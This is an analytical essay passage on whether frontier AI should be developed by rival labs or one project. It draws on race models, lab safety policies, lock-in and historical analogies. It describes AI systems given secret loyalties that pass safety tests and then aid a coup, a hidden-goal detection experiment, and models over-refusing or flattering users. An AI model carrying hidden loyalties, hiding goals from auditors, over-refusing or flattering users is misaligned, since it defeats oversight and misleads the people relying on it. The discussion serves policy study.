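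Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much slower and safer development might be under a rule that binds every lab. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
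| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan borrowed the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between rows mean more than the individual figures. In the last row, labs would also have to limit work on making AI more capable to just 0.06 percent of their computing power, which is almost a halt.

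In the model, most of the pressure to race comes from the prize for leading. Three racing labs will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5. Only the 0.25 would remain under a common rule or with a single lab that had no rivals, so merging the three labs has no advantage in this model over one rule for all of them. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who would make either solution less effective.

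Making every lab do more safety work reduces risk less than limiting the labs' speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that labs devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowered the risk from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs then raced faster and undid part of the gain.

Another pair of models leads to a different lesson about knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the danger of getting ahead of safety is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices.

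*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop only once. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but a moderate improvement can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first. These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who studied what teams know about their rivals' ability before making their only choice. When firms can respond to each other, each needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace.

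Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a competitor's position in the race also matters. In its laboratory game, two players chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, and falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe move.

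In these models, rivalry raises the risk when being first is valuable enough and nothing restrains the racers, but the models differ on whether one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company credibly promises to go slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway, and they may speed up if the prize is small compared with what the losers keep.

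### What rivalry has done so far

The companies' safety policies show both effects of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar clause. Such clauses are understandable, since one company's caution may achieve little once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

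Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more likely than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company had a commercial reason to look for the other's faults, which internal testers at a merged project would lack. Nearly all the models from both companies shared the fault of sometimes telling users what they wanted to hear.

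Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about how well these work over time.

Anthropic provided a more expensive test on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had postponed its next model's *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to other work,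 including alignment.

Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. It is almost half of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading public models in early December, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the race to the bottom, in which no company can slow down at all, though Anthropic could wait partly because it was ahead.

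The effect on everyone else looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is one day for every two or three weeks Anthropic gave up, roughly what one would expect if its rivals carry on as before. If they slow down in response, the estimate will be too low, but days after the announcement it was too early to tell whether they would. A single project with no close rival could have gained far more time from the same delay, if its leaders wanted to stop.

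## Does unified control make lock-in more likely?

A project with no close rival could slow down, but it could also make its own power permanent. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, illustrates this danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by comparing the present to China's Warring States period, when many doctrines competed. One eventually won and stayed dominant for some two thousand years, and he fears that AI could let a set of values dominate for much longer.

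### How one school won

Chinese tradition calls the competing doctrines the Hundred Schools of Thought, and four of them mattered most. Confucians taught self-improvement and duties that depended on relationships, so a man owed his father more than he owed a stranger. Mohists thought people should care about everyone impartially, live without luxury and do whatever helped the most people. Legalists trusted harsh punishments and a powerful state, while Daoists thought rulers should interfere less. The word "schools" is used loosely here. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, probably only the Confucians and Mohists had organised schools, and later scholars invented the label "Legalist".

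Qin's ministers favoured Legalist ideas, and after the conquest they tried to suppress the alternatives, partly by burning books. The dynasty lasted 15 years. In popular versions of the story, such as a video by A Happier World based on MacAskill's book, Confucianism then quickly took over.

Confucians took well over a century to become powerful at the Han court. The early court combined Daoist beliefs and a search for immortality with Legalist policies, which it justified in Confucian terms. One Han history says that a Confucian, Master Yuan Gu, had to fight a boar in a pigpen because he told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was the talk of a menial. The historian Liang Cai found only six Confucians among the senior officials of Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC. Twelve reached leading positions in 25 years under a later emperor, Xuan. Historians used to credit Wu with making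 Confucianism the state doctrine, but Cai thinks that Confucians, once they had risen, exaggerated their earlier importance to make their success look legitimate.

### How examinations renewed the doctrine

Under the Han, most officials got their posts through recommendations, though a state academy also tested students on the classics. The written examinations that the Sui had made regular became much more important under the Song. They kept Confucianism in place through a cycle:

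1. The government decided which texts and commentaries candidates had to know.
2. Families who wanted a son in office paid for years of study, and schools taught what the examiners would ask.
3. The candidates who had best mastered the texts became officials.
4. Those officials set and marked later examinations, and raised or taught many of the next candidates.

Ambition was enough to sustain the cycle, even if nobody believed the doctrine. The cycle could also survive a change of dynasty, because a conqueror needed trained officials and most of them were Confucians. The Mongols let the examinations lapse but brought them back in 1315, with the commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi as the standard. His commentaries remained the standard, with interruptions, until the Qing abolished the examinations in 1905.

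The doctrine's content changed a great deal. Zhu Xi, who died in 1200, gave Confucianism a theory of the cosmos that drew heavily on Buddhism and Daoism. The Song government banned his teaching as "false learning" in his last years, little more than a century before it became the official standard. In 1394 the first Ming emperor had about 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*, including some that put the people above the ruler, though a later emperor restored them. In the seventeenth century the scholar Yan Ruoqu showed that parts of the *Documents* were forgeries, but examination candidates kept studying them.

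In *The Inception and Displacement of Confucianism*, Joseph Levenson asked what connected Confucius, an unsuccessful adviser in a collapsing feudal society, with the powerful Confucians of later bureaucratic empires. The name "Confucian" may exaggerate the continuity. In a sixth-century collection of arguments about Buddhism, the historian T. H. Barrett found the term often translated as "Confucianism" only once. Buddhism's opponents usually described themselves as followers of teachings on ritual or good name.

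Rival teachings survived too. Buddhism and Daoism flourished in private religious life, while Confucianism dominated government and education. Of the main early schools, only the Mohists clearly died out as an organised movement.

MacAskill also points to the World Values Survey, in which people in countries with a Confucian heritage still give similar answers, but he calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. He removed other claims about the long-term effects of history from the book after commissioning a review of the statistics behind them. Asterisk's review of *What We Owe The Future* criticizes the book for sometimes showing only that lasting influence is possible. The Confucian case does show this, but a canon and a way of choosing officials lasted best, while people's beliefs changed considerably.

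Such persistence did not require political unity either. Korea and Vietnam ran their own Confucian examinations, and Korea's rulers were in some ways stricter about Zhu Xi's teachings than China's. Medieval western Europe had hundreds of rulers but was less religiously tolerant than China. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) puts the death toll at about 200,000 and notes that the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. One Church could enforce its doctrine across many states, as it could later in Italy.

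AI development already has something like the examination cycle. Companies write down how their models should behave, use existing models to produce and grade training material, and train the next models on the results. If a single project controlled frontier AI, it alone would set the standards for this process. Several companies could set different standards, though they could also choose similar ones.

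### What used to end a regime

Something always ended or loosened the regimes of the past:

| What loosened a regime's hold | Chinese example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Qin fell within four years of the First Emperor's death | Rulers might live indefinitely, or leave AI systems to carry out their wishes |
| Rebellion | Rebels drove the Mongols out of Beijing in 1368 | AI soldiers and police would not have to sympathise with the crowd |
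| Administrative decay | Qing officials collected unofficial fees for themselves | AI officials might all follow the same instructions, and other AI systems could check them |
| Invasion | The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 | Nothing, unless the regime had no strong rivals or defence became much easier than attack |
| Outside ideas | Buddhism arrived from India, and foreign defeats helped to end the examinations | Censorship would be cheaper, but would be complete only if it applied everywhere |

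*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how AI could do this. It defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty. Before a certain moment, many long-run outcomes are possible for some feature of the world, and afterwards only a few of them remain likely. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing, but only within a narrow range.

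Suppose a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. As MacAskill summarises the argument, it could:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. Give that AGI control of the police and army, or design every military and police AI to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. Regularly restart an original copy to check whether the systems in use have drifted from their goals.

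Copies make accidental loss very unlikely. If three copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of destruction in a year, and the government replaces any it loses, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. A war or a well-planned attack could still destroy all three at once.

No emperor could have taken the fourth step. Confucian scholars argued for centuries about what Confucius had meant, but nobody could ask him. MacAskill compares restarting the AGI to the Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

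All this depends on first giving an AI exactly the intended goals. Developers cannot yet do that reliably or check that they have succeeded. If they tried too early, they might lock in a mistake or lose control to an AI with goals of its own.

Rulers might also be succeeded by copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. If most new minds were AI systems, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted, a later dictator might not need surveillance because nobody would want to rebel. A democracy could also lock itself in by creating new minds that shared all its present moral views.

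A regime would not need these technologies at the start. MacAskill suggests that it could use a short period of security to prepare for a longer one, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. For example, suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first 10 years, 5 percent in the next 20, 2.5 percent in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

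If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade instead, the government would have about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 500 years. To last permanently, a regime has to keep lowering that risk, which no past dynasty did for long.

A country could use AI to prevent internal rebellion and administrative decay, and perhaps to solve the problem of succession, even if it still had strong rivals abroad. But only a worldwide authority could be sure that no invaders or foreign ideas would ever arrive. A single national project would therefore make lock-in easier at home, and could make lock-in global if the project gained a decisive lead.

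### How a small group could seize power

Until now, anyone who seized a government has needed many people to help, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Some units changed sides, others refused to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

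- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- People inside an AI project could give its models secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every safety test and then help with a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

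Merging the developers makes the last two, exclusive access and secret loyalties, easier to achieve. Leaders of a single project could have the best AI to themselves, while the head of one of five companies would face four rivals with comparable systems. Secret loyalties in the single project's models would be harder for outsiders to spot. They would also be more useful, because every ministry and regiment would depend on models from the same source.

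In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its weights or training data, failed. Outsiders trying to check a secretive project would often be in the fourth team's position. They would probably also be looking for a subtler fault, because the researchers designed theirs to be found.

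Five companies also have five sets of leaders who might try to seize power. If each set is as likely to try as a single project's leaders would be, then, as with accidents, divided control is safer only if rivals stop more than about four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Rivals might manage that if they were close behind and could see what was happening, but probably not if one company were already far ahead.

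The risk of lock-in also depends on who runs a single project. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that a company would by default build AGI to follow its chief executive or its board. The chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, so Forethought prefers a project under several democratic governments, where the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It would not extend membership to every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. However, today's governments can change, and a coalition would only modestly limit a member that held the computers and just over half the votes.

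The coup report recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest systems with several institutions, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one independent supplier. A merged project could adopt the first two measures, but the third needs at least two suppliers.

### Lock-in without a ruler

Dividing control among several rulers does not guarantee that people can still change course. During the Warring States period, each king ruled his own state but had little power over the competition between states, so none could safely give up conscription and heavy taxes while his neighbours kept them.

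*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how something similar could happen with AI. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI can do the work, generate the state's revenue and fight the wars, those reasons weaken. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement can look sensible, and nobody needs to plan a takeover, but people could eventually lose the economic and political means to reverse the changes.

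The paper argues from incentives but does not test how strong they would be. People who own AI companies, or who still vote, might use AI to protect their interests, and rival governments could agree on limits. But if the process occurs, more competitors would increase the pressure behind it, whereas a single authority could in principle stop it.

Competition is more likely to lock in a bad choice when whoever changes first loses. A country that disarms alone, for example, may be conquered. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for plausible cases of permanent technological lock-in and found "approximately zero". The usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, is supposedly an inferior standard that nobody could abandon without losing out. It doesn't fit the pattern, because a typist who switches gains even if nobody else does, and someone who expected to type for a million years would take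 the trouble. The evidence that QWERTY was worse also came largely from August Dvorak, who was promoting his own rival layout.

An early division of resources could also become permanent. Conquest has repeatedly redrawn the political map, but MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, whoever held territory at that point could keep it. He thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, so the first groups to settle space could divide most of the future's resources among themselves for good. Several powers could also deliberately make an arrangement permanent by signing a treaty and building every military and police AI in their territories to enforce it. This might prevent a terrible war, but it could also protect each government from its own people.

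Separate companies might also spread the same values. Their models already share many errors, and they now influence the people whose writing trains later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that feedback between models and users could entrench beliefs, including false ones. It also found, in real conversations with OpenAI's models, lasting drops in the variety of what users discussed after the company released new versions. The drops fit the hypothesis, but new versions also attract different users and new uses, so the conversations alone cannot establish the cause. Having five companies would protect against this kind of entrenchment only if their models disagreed in important ways.

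### Is permanent lock-in believable?

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values. In the other, many groups compete until the values that spread best become the most common. Hanson doubts the first because immortality does not produce stable values. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, but their values still change. Software has no fixed lifespan either, but people have to keep changing it and it tends to stop working. He thinks MacAskill's fears depend on one AI suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely.

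*AGI and Lock-in* answers the point about immortality with an enforcer that does not rely on long life alone. Operators can compare the enforcer with its original version and replace it if it has drifted, which is impossible with a city. Nobody knows whether this would work for an AI that had to deal with a changing world for centuries. The enforcer might fail if it were too rigid to learn, but if it learned freely, it might reinterpret its constitution as thoroughly as Zhu Xi reinterpreted Confucius. The mathematics of leads also allows one AI to outgrow the others, but only if rivals cannot copy the leader fast enough.

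Hanson also criticizes MacAskill's call for institutions strong enough to stop any one set of values from winning too early, which is meant to give people time to reflect. Hanson replies that a central power able to limit competition is itself the most likely cause of lock-in, and that values would converge much more slowly without one. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in the book as the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. The problem remains, because institutions powerful enough to prevent lock-in would also be powerful enough to cause it.

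The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in the Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, called it contentious to assume that society is easy to shape now and will be rigid later. Some of his readers were harsher. One accepted that beliefs can become very hard to dislodge, but found it laughable to think they could stay fixed for millions of years, and narcissistic to think one's own time so special.

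MacAskill's essay rebuts the claim that past change guarantees future change by pointing out that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. But this doesn't show that history will settle too. Nobody has evidence about the next million years. A regime that AI kept in power for 300 years would still be bad enough, and a claim about 300 years is much less extraordinary than one about a million.

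Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objected that MacAskill and his allies act as legislators for humanity without anyone's consent. He argued that they value variety and open-mindedness but have no theory of how to live with people who are cautious, closed-minded or firmly opposed to their goals. Such people may resist. Joshua Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, similarly noted that openness is itself a value. MacAskill could answer that somebody will choose the values of powerful AI anyway, so it is better to discuss them openly. But when a single project makes that choice, it affects more people and leaves them fewer alternatives. Schliesser's objection is therefore stronger against a monopoly than against separate developers.

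### Could a temporary monopoly end?

One compromise would be to unify control for the most dangerous years and then divide it again. Forethought recommends that a joint AGI project start under an interim agreement, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 with the United States holding 61 percent of the votes. A permanent agreement that reduced the American share took effect in 1973. The United States had good reason to agree, because an international telephone network is of little use without other countries to call. A project with superintelligent AI might not need anyone else's cooperation.

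The Roman Republic had a longer record of temporary power. In an emergency the consuls could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office as expected. Their soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home, and the other magistrates remained in place. Later generals had armies that depended on them personally for land and rewards. Sulla used such an army to make himself dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, although he eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC and held the office until he was assassinated. A promise to step down was more reliable when the people holding the weapons were loyal to something other than the dictator, and AI systems loyal to a ruler could remove that safeguard.

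Leaders of an AI monopoly would also have respectable reasons to keep control. By the time the agreement expired, the technology would be more powerful, rivals might be less careful, and some danger would surely remain. Each extension could give the project time to make the next one easier to obtain. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a good process might grow in the same way, with a short period of reflection leading to a longer one. *Viatopia* is MacAskill's word for a state of society that can guide itself towards a very good future without first deciding what that future should be. But both processes would begin with a temporary authority asking for more time, and outsiders might find it hard to tell whether it was guiding society towards viatopia or entrenching itself.

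The technology behind lock-in could also help to enforce an end to unified control. Developers might train the project's AI systems to refuse its leaders' orders after a certain date, or to release the models to the member governments. The governments would need to be able to check that this training had worked and that nobody could undo it, and inspectors may not have good enough methods in time.

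Without such methods, a temporary monopoly probably can't be relied on to end unless people outside it keep the power to end it. Several governments could each hold working copies of the models and enough computers to run them, and some could keep control of chip factories that the project still needed. They would have to arrange this before the project began, while its leaders still needed their agreement.

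## How much can two regions' histories tell us about AI?

England had coal close to its towns, Europe's Atlantic ports were nearer to the Americas than China's were, and people in north-western Europe married unusually late. Scholars have used each of these facts to explain why Europe industrialised first. Political division is one of many differences between the two regions, and comparing only these two cannot show which ones mattered.

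Historians also chose these two regions because they already knew the outcome, a practice social scientists call *selecting on the outcome*. A researcher who starts from a success and looks back for causes will find many possible ones, but may miss the places that had the same features and failed.

A rough calculation shows how little one success can prove. Suppose that four large regions could have industrialised first, and that only Europe was lastingly divided. If division made no difference and the regions were otherwise equally likely to be first, Europe had a one in four chance. If division was necessary, the first region had to be Europe. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely beforehand should now give the second a probability of

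$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.8$$

That is less impressive than it looks, because the same event gives an equal boost to late marriage and to anything else that only Europe had. Turchin argues that an explanation based entirely on a unique feature of Europe may be true, but that nobody can test it, because Europe has infinitely many unique features. Historians need other evidence, such as the studies of printing and censorship, to choose between these explanations.

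The two regions also influenced each other, so their histories are not separate experiments. Europe got paper and gunpowder from China. Once Britain had industrialised, other countries copied it or fell under European rule, so we can't know when, if ever, China would have industrialised by itself. Scheidel's boldest claim, and the hardest to check, is that without Western Europe the escape from poverty would most likely not have happened at all (quoted by the Substack writer michaelgheller in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*).

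### Where else was power divided?

Scheidel compares Europe with East Asia, South Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa by estimating what share of each region's people lived under its most populous state. Two thousand years ago, these four regions held at least nine in ten of the world's people. In the first chapter of *Escape from Rome*, excerpted on Perlego, he explains that he counts people instead of land because the two can differ widely. In 1815, for example, Russia ruled half of Europe's territory but only a quarter of its population. The estimates are very rough, but he thinks they can usually distinguish an empire with a third of a region's people from one with more than half. In his own summary, he concludes that conditions favoured large empires most in East Asia and least in Europe, with South Asia and the Middle East in between.

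South Asia, the "in between" case, was divided for much of its history. The historian Michael Mann calls large realms the exception there. The Maurya empire ruled nearly the whole subcontinent in the third century BC, the Guptas held the north from about 320 to 500, and the Mughals arrived in the 1520s. In the thousand years between the Guptas and the Mughals, only the Delhi sultanate came close to uniting the subcontinent, and it held most of the south for only a few decades.

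The Middle East had more empires, but it was also divided for long periods after the Abbasid caliphate began to break up in the ninth century. Rival courts then competed for scholars much as Europe's did later, though no industrial revolution followed. One of those scholars, the philosopher and physician Ibn Sina, moved from one Persian court to another around the year 1000, reportedly to avoid serving the powerful Mahmud of Ghazni. He wrote a medical textbook that European universities used for centuries.

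Scheidel argues that even a short-lived empire could do damage, because each new one interrupted the competition between states and cut short the gains that had been building up. In the passages michaelgheller quotes, he therefore requires empire to be persistently absent. This is plausible, but it protects the theory from almost any counterexample. Europe needed more than a thousand years after Rome fell, and no other region in his main comparison has gone without empire long enough to test the theory by that standard.

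Southeast Asia is therefore the most useful case. Like western Europe, it was sheltered from the steppe and, according to Turchin, lacked repeated large empires, yet it did not industrialise first. Scheidel's summary instead groups it with East Asia as a place where large states kept forming, and he leaves it out of his main count because it is much smaller than the other regions. The disagreement is partly about scale, since a kingdom can dominate the Irrawaddy valley in Burma without dominating Southeast Asia. But if specialists cannot agree on whether the best test case was divided, it provides little evidence about the effects of division.

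Division may have produced less there because the states were too weak. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with Southeast Asia's many "tiny and fragile" ones. Reason's reviewer thinks that Southeast Asia never developed the stable borders and governments that made division productive in Europe, and that the Middle East and South Asia didn't either when they were divided. Koyama cites Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney's finding that European rulers began to stay in power longer than Middle Eastern ones from the ninth century, which fits this view. However, Chinese emperors became more secure at about the same time, so stability did not depend on having rivals.

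India's last period of division ended too abruptly to tell us much. Kaveh Yazdani argues, in a book that Ghosh reviews in *Modernity and Capitalism*, that Mysore and Gujarat were comparable with other Eurasian regions in some technologies, in farming and in finance. Mysore's rulers, at war with their neighbours and the British, built iron-cased rockets that British engineers later copied. Britain's conquest of the kingdom in 1799, rather than internal stagnation, cut its development short.

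### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Three different claims about division are easy to confuse:

- **Division was sufficient** if it was enough by itself to bring about industrialisation. The evidence is against this. India and the Middle East were divided for centuries without industrialising, and so was medieval Europe. Scheidel does not claim it either. He also credits Europe's shared culture, much of it inherited from Rome, and in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome* he calls it unanswerable whether division without that culture would have been enough.
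- **Division was necessary** if industrialisation could not have begun without it. No unified region industrialised first, which fits, but there was only one first time.
- **Division was helpful** if it improved the chances. This claim can survive exceptions, and evidence from within a region counts towards it, such as banned books finding printers abroad.

The evidence supports the third claim reasonably well, though less well than its supporters sometimes suggest. Turchin lists other groups of rival states that innovated quickly, including classical Greece, medieval northern Italy and the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns. But this list, too, includes only rivals that innovated. A fair test would also include rivals that fought for centuries and invented nothing. To address this problem, Turchin proposes that many scholars pool what they know about past societies in large databases,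 so that researchers can compare hundreds of cases.

The claim that division was helpful is also the one that matters for AI. A government deciding whether to merge its AI companies needs to know how large the benefits of division are compared with the drawbacks, not whether a unified Europe could have produced the steam engine. History provides no usable number for that comparison.

### Companies are not kingdoms

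Unlike a king, an AI company operates under a government that can regulate it, merge it with its rivals or take it over. In 1602, for example, the government of the Dutch Republic pressed several Dutch trading companies to merge into the Dutch East India Company. Their competition had raised the price of spices in Asia and lowered it at home. The government gave the new company a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia, which it kept renewing until the 1790s. The merger ended the rivalry among the Dutch companies but not the one between countries, since the English East India Company remained a competitor throughout.

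AI companies resemble the towns, universities and churches inside European states more than the states themselves. Scheidel thinks Europe's division into separate states was important, and so was the division of power within them, which forced kings to bargain with nobles, bishops and merchants. Turchin accepts the argument about competition between states but is not convinced that divided power inside them contributed much to Europe's development. A merger of American AI companies would remove only division within a country, whose benefits are more disputed, so European history is harder to cite against it. The historical argument applies much more directly to a worldwide monopoly, which would remove both kinds of division.

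Companies also copy one another far faster than states could. Turchin describes European competition as a kind of evolution, in which states that failed to cooperate internally disappeared and the survivors imitated whatever worked. Poland-Lithuania's parliament, for example, was paralysed for generations before the country's neighbours divided it up between 1772 and 1795. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and anyone with access to the file can copy it over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Rivals without access still need months to train something similar. Fast copying spreads good methods, but it can also spread a flaw to every developer before anyone finds it, whereas a bad law in Poland did not spread to other states.

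The benefits of European division took far longer to appear than AI policymakers could wait. Scheidel writes of an environment that shaped Europe for fifty generations. Anyone who compared Song China with Europe in the year 1000 would have had good reason to recommend unity, and that advice would have seemed sensible for several more centuries. Nobody had the power to end Europe's division, which Scheidel describes as "inadvertent but not accidental".

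Governments can choose how to organise AI and can, in principle, change their minds. But if the dangerous period lasts five years, the benefits of division that take generations to build up hardly count. Its quick effects matter most, including good ones, such as giving a dissenting engineer another employer to go to, and bad ones, such as starting an arms race.

### Does division still pay?

Even a correct account of early modern Europe might no longer apply, because the best size for a competitor depends on technology. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues make this point about China's examinations in the Confucian classics. The examinations were an advantage in a preindustrial society because they could staff an efficient government, but they later became a handicap because they could not produce a scientific revolution.

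Small size also became a handicap for Italy's city-states once France and Spain began to field much larger armies. *Beware the illusion of sovereignty* (2026), published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance, describes how the cities became territories or puppets of the great powers one by one between 1503 and 1533. It presents this as a warning to present-day Europe, though it acknowledges that the circumstances are hardly comparable.

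The *Financial Times* columnist Wolf (2025), in *Can a fragmented Europe continue to prosper?*, asks whether the same thing is happening to the whole continent. He compares Europe's old states to scorpions in a bottle, each of which had to grow a venomous sting to survive. The bottle is now the world, he argues, and the most dangerous scorpions are the size of empires. The European Union has 450 million people, many more than the United States, but its productivity is falling behind and it still depends on American protection. Wolf thinks large markets and dense clusters like Silicon Valley have an advantage in the most advanced technologies, but Europeans might neither accept such clusters nor manage to build them. Nixon (2025), in *Europe's Future Hinges on Greater Unity*, gives a mundane example of the inefficiency that division causes. The EU has 18 clearing and 21 settlement markets,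 the systems that complete financial trades, while the United States has one of each.

Wolf leaves the question open. He writes that fragmentation may now be "an insuperable handicap", but that huge states still risk becoming rigid, and he sees signs of this in China's over-centralised power. Neither possibility contradicts Scheidel, because China and the United States, though continental in size, have to compete with each other and so lack the security of an empire without equals.

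Frontier AI has a similar problem of scale. Each developer must pay for enormous data centres, and if the cost keeps rising faster than revenue, fewer companies will be able to afford them. Splitting the same chips among twenty developers would make each one weaker, and some might be too small to survive, as the Florentine republic was in 1530. So the useful number of competitors could shrink even if competition remained valuable.

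### Which mechanisms carry over?

The historical mechanisms depended on conditions that frontier AI meets to very different degrees:

| Historical mechanism | Condition it needs | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers competed for talent | Skilled people can move, and rivals want them | Yes among American companies; much less between the United States and China |
| Many rulers could each back an unlikely idea | They judge independently | Partly: the main developers follow similar approaches |
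| Scholars built on one another's discoveries | Results are public | Less than before, though open-weight models and distillation spread some of them |
| Dissenters found refuge | The refuge is out of the first ruler's reach | Yes against an employer; against a government, only abroad |
| Neighbours survived a state's collapse | Damage stays local | Usually for a faulty product; not for an engineered pandemic |
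| Coalitions stopped would-be conquerors | Rivals see the danger and have time to act | Probably at the present pace; doubtful in an intelligence explosion |
| Successful institutions replaced failed ones | Failures are visible and survivable | Yes for ordinary faults; perhaps not for hidden goals in a very capable system |
| Empires kept the peace over a wide area | No strong rival remains outside | Only if the project is worldwide |

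Adding up the answers would be misleading because AI meets the conditions best where the stakes are ordinary, as with hiring and faulty products, and worst where people fear a catastrophe. History is therefore a better guide to how rivalry will affect the AI industry in a normal year than to whether rivalry would help in the most dangerous year.

### A closer precedent

Governments have argued before about putting a dangerous new technology under a single authority. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The idea came from a report that Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. The reasoning was that inspection alone would fail, because if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove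 what each one was for. If only the international body could run such plants, finding any other plant would be enough to prove a violation.

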